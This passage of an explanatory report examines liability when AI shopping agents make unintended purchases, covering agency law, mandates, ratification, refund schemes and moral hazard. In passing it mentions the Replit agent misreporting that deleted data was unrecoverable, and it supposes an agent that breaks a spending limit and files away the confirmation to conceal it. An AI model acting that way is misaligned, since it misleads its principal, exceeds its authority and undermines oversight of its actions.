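| Authority | The agent had power to bind the principal | The US bank in a dispute over an unauthorised transfer; otherwise, usually whoever relies on the agent's act | The instruction, the mandate, the decision to hand over the card | The permission had ended, or the other side knew of a limit |
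| Intent | The principal did not want this done | Usually the principal, in a claim against the agent's provider | The original request, the agent's restatement, a prompt complaint | The principal may simply regret the purchase |

The traveller's strongest evidence is about intent, which matters least to the bank. Intent matters much more in a claim against the agent's provider, but the provider probably holds the original request. Ashfords recommends that companies offering agent payments agree in advance who verifies the mandate, who keeps the record of each decision and who bears the losses.

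### The agent's logs and its explanation

An agent can leave three kinds of record. Its action log lists the pages it opened, the requests it sent and the replies it received, with times. It may also have written out some reasoning before it acted. The third is the explanation it gives if someone asks afterwards why it acted as it did.

The action log is usually the most useful evidence, particularly if software outside the model wrote it. It can show that at 02:14 the agent received an itinerary with a one-hour connection, and that it paid at 02:15. The airline's records can confirm both events. The log cannot show how much the length of the connection influenced the agent's choice.

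An agent's later explanation of its actions is much weaker evidence. A language model does not store a memory of how it reached a decision. When someone asks for its reasons, it writes a new answer based on the text it can see, which may include the question. It is likely to apologise if asked "Why did you ignore my connection?" and may confidently say yes if asked "Did you choose the cheapest suitable flight?" Neither answer is much help to a bank deciding a dispute. The Replit agent was wrong even about a fact that someone could check when it told its user that his deleted data could not be recovered.

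The provider could learn more by running the task again. Suppose the agent picks the bad ticket in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 10 of 100 when the other flights cost the same as it. Then price probably drove the choice, whatever explanation the agent gives. This test works only if the provider has kept the same model and an exact copy of the search results. Even then, it shows only what the agent tends to do and can't establish what happened in the original run.

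Bhatia and Neuman observe another problem with long audit logs, which is that developers design them for investigators who arrive months later, not for a user who has to decide something now. They recommend a short summary of what the agent completed, what it undid, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse. The traveller could use this summary at breakfast, while the airline can still resell the seat.

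### How much a matching mandate proves

A mandate records the limits the traveller approved. A purchase that matches the mandate is only weak evidence that the traveller wanted it, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Agents make 1,000 purchases. Of these, 20 are unintended, and the users dispute 18 of them. The other 980 are intended, but users dispute about 10 of those anyway because they regret the purchase, forget it or hope for free goods. There are 28 disputes in total, so the probability that a disputed purchase was unintended is

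18 ÷ (18 + 10) ≈ 64%.

Now suppose that a matching mandate exists for half of the unintended purchases in dispute and for 95% of the intended ones.

| | Unintended | Intended | Share unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| The purchase matches a mandate | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| No matching mandate | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |

Finding a matching mandate lowers the probability that a purchase was unintended only from 64% to about 49%, because many unintended purchases, including the bad Lisbon ticket, also match their mandates. If only 5% of unintended purchases did, the probability would fall to about 9%.

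The lack of a matching mandate is far more informative, since it raises the probability to 95%. In this example, a reviewer could safely and quickly refund customers with no matching mandate and spend more time on the others.

When a purchase matches the mandate, other evidence can help show whether the user intended it. Suppose 60% of users complain within an hour of an unintended purchase and 10% do so after an intended one, whether or not the purchase matches the mandate. About 85% of matching purchases with a quick complaint would then be unintended. The reviewer would learn more from the time of the complaint than from the mandate.

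The result also depends on how many people dispute purchases they wanted. If there were 30 such disputes instead of 10, only 38% of all disputes would concern unintended purchases, and the share would fall to 24% among disputes with a matching mandate. Merchants and consumer groups may therefore disagree about what a mandate proves simply because they disagree about how many customers are honest.

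None of these percentages determines who should pay. The traveller may never have wanted the ticket and still owe the airline for it.

### Accepting a purchase afterwards

A principal can also adopt an act the agent had no authority to do. This is called ratification, and it generally gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal can ratify by agreeing expressly or by behaving in a way that reasonably suggests agreement.

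Suppose the agent ignored the $400 limit and bought a direct flight for $450. The traveller sees the price in the confirmation on Monday and flies on Friday without objecting. The traveller has then ratified the purchase and cannot accept the seat while rejecting the price, because a principal has to ratify the whole transaction or none of it.

Silence is harder to interpret. It is stronger evidence of acceptance when the traveller knew the important facts, could easily have objected and had reason to think the airline would take silence as acceptance. It is not clear that a traveller who never opened the email accepted anything. A principal who ratifies without knowing the important facts is generally not bound.

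This requirement is hard to apply when the agent also manages the traveller's inbox. The agent might book the $450 flight, receive the confirmation and file it under "Travel" before the traveller sees it. The law often treats a principal as knowing what their agent knows, but it would be perverse to apply that rule here, because the agent could then ratify its own unauthorised purchase by hiding the evidence. Silence should count as ratification only after a message with the price and a simple way to object has reached the traveller.

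A traveller can use the ticket without approving the purchase. If the airline refuses a refund and the traveller has to be in Lisbon, taking the flight may be the best way to limit the loss. The traveller would then have little chance of recovering the fare from the airline. Ratification normally also ends the principal's claim against the agent for exceeding its authority, but agency law has traditionally made an exception for principals who had to accept the act to protect themselves. Before departure, the traveller should tell the provider that they are taking the flight but do not accept the extra $50.

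Payment rules on benefits are stricter. Under Regulation E, a benefit can defeat a consumer's claim, and the definition of an unauthorised transfer contains nothing about whether the consumer knew of the benefit. If an agent renews a photo storage plan without permission, the customer may benefit for months before noticing. Visa has likewise defined compelling evidence as information meant to prove that the cardholder received the goods or "otherwise benefited". A customer who wants to dispute an agent's purchase should therefore stop using what the agent bought and offer to return it.

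Repeated acceptance can also affect later purchases. If the traveller accepts three $410 flights without comment, the agent has some reason to believe the $400 limit is flexible.

### Who should bear the loss?

A rule can leave the loss from an unintended purchase with the principal, or move it to the merchant, the agent's provider or a guarantor such as a card issuer.

| Who pays | The main advantage | The main problem |
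|---|---|---|
| Principal | Encourages clear instructions and careful choice of agents | The principal can't inspect or repair the agent |
| Merchant | Encourages clear product pages and easy cancellation | The merchant usually never saw the instruction |
| Agent's provider | Encourages the company that can fix the agent to do so | Providers may refuse difficult tasks or raise prices |
| Guarantor | Pays the principal quickly without a lawsuit | Others may become careless with the guarantor's money |

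The mandate example shows how a provider's liability affects its incentive to prevent mistakes. If each of the 20 unintended purchases wastes $385, the total loss is $7,700, or $7.70 per purchase across all 1,000. Suppose the provider could add a check that costs $1 per purchase and prevents half of these mistakes. The check would cost $1,000 and prevent $3,850 in losses, so a provider that pays for every mistake would add it. But if only one affected user in ten recovers the money from the provider, the check saves the provider only $385, and it has little financial reason to add it.

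Individual users cannot make this improvement themselves. They can write better instructions, but nobody can list every way a flight might be unsuitable. Making users bear every loss would mostly lead them to avoid agents.

Merchants would have a stronger reason to refuse agents if they bore the loss. Many are already unsure whether they would be liable. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* reports that, in a survey of 100 senior staff at UK online retailers, 24% said liability for a disputed £2,000 agent purchase would depend on the circumstances. It makes sense for a merchant to bear the loss if it misdescribed the product or should have recognised an obvious mistake, but not if it only did what its customer's agent asked.

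Banks can avoid some disputes by declining payments made by agents. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with card numbers its customers have given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payment company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with one-time virtual cards. But merchants complain that these count as commercial cards, which cost them more to accept even when the purchase isn't disputed.

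### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express has offered to act as a guarantor. It announced the cover on 14 April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The outline terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describe it as future protection, with full terms to follow. They set several conditions:

- The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
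- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express the purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The customer must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

American Express's cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges the customer incurs as a direct result of the error. Customers can still use the ordinary dispute process. But American Express may reject claims where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

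The $450 ticket should qualify if the authenticated intent included the $400 limit. The $385 ticket probably would not, because it matched everything the traveller had specified. Adding "with a comfortable connection" might not help, since American Express could call "comfortable" subjective. "At least two hours between flights" would be much safer. The cover is therefore mainly for purchases that break a stated limit, and it probably excludes those that meet the stated terms but miss their purpose.

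This restriction keeps the cover affordable. In the invented example, 9 of the 18 disputed unintended purchases had no matching mandate, and refunding only those would cost $3,465 per 1,000 purchases instead of $6,930 for all 18. The restriction also spares American Express from deciding what customers meant by words like "nice".

*ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet, whose users approve every purchase, is the first product to use the developer kit. If American Express treats the approved cart as the customer's intent, an error would qualify only when the agent's purchase differed from the cart. A user who approved a bad itinerary would get nothing, even if the agent had chosen it carelessly.

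### Cheap refunds and careless agents

If refunds are easy, users have less reason to check purchases, and developers have less reason to prevent mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman, who worry mainly about developers, compare it with the disputed theory that seatbelts and better brakes make people drive less carefully.

Their concern is reasonable, but it depends on who pays for the refund. A refund that is easy for the traveller to get can still be expensive for the provider. If American Express refunds the $450 ticket and recovers the money from the agent's provider, the provider has a strong financial reason to enforce the limit next time. If American Express absorbs the cost, the provider has little reason to do so unless it risks losing its registration. A guarantor could also charge each provider according to its record, as insurers do with drivers. An agent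 with 20 errors per 1,000 purchases would then cost its provider more to insure than one with five.

Bhatia and Neuman propose counting every reversed action against the agent, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This would help with purchases that users cancel for free, since those never appear in a guarantor's claims. But it would also give providers a reason to discourage cancellations or label them as changes of mind, so an airline or card issuer should keep its own count.

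Users may also abuse refunds. The UK's experience with fraud reimbursement is somewhat reassuring, because firms there have rejected only a few claims for lack of care. But shoppers have more to gain from abuse than fraud victims, who received nothing for their payment, because shoppers may already have used what they bought. Requiring a return first, as American Express does, removes most of the reward for a false claim. This is less effective for flights, since a traveller who no longer wants to go loses nothing by giving back the ticket.

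A small excess, such as the first $20 of each claim, would discourage some of these claims. It would also discourage honest users from reporting small errors, and their reports may be the only sign that an agent is overcharging thousands of people by a few dollars each. The provider could refund the excess whenever it found from its own log that the agent had broken a limit.
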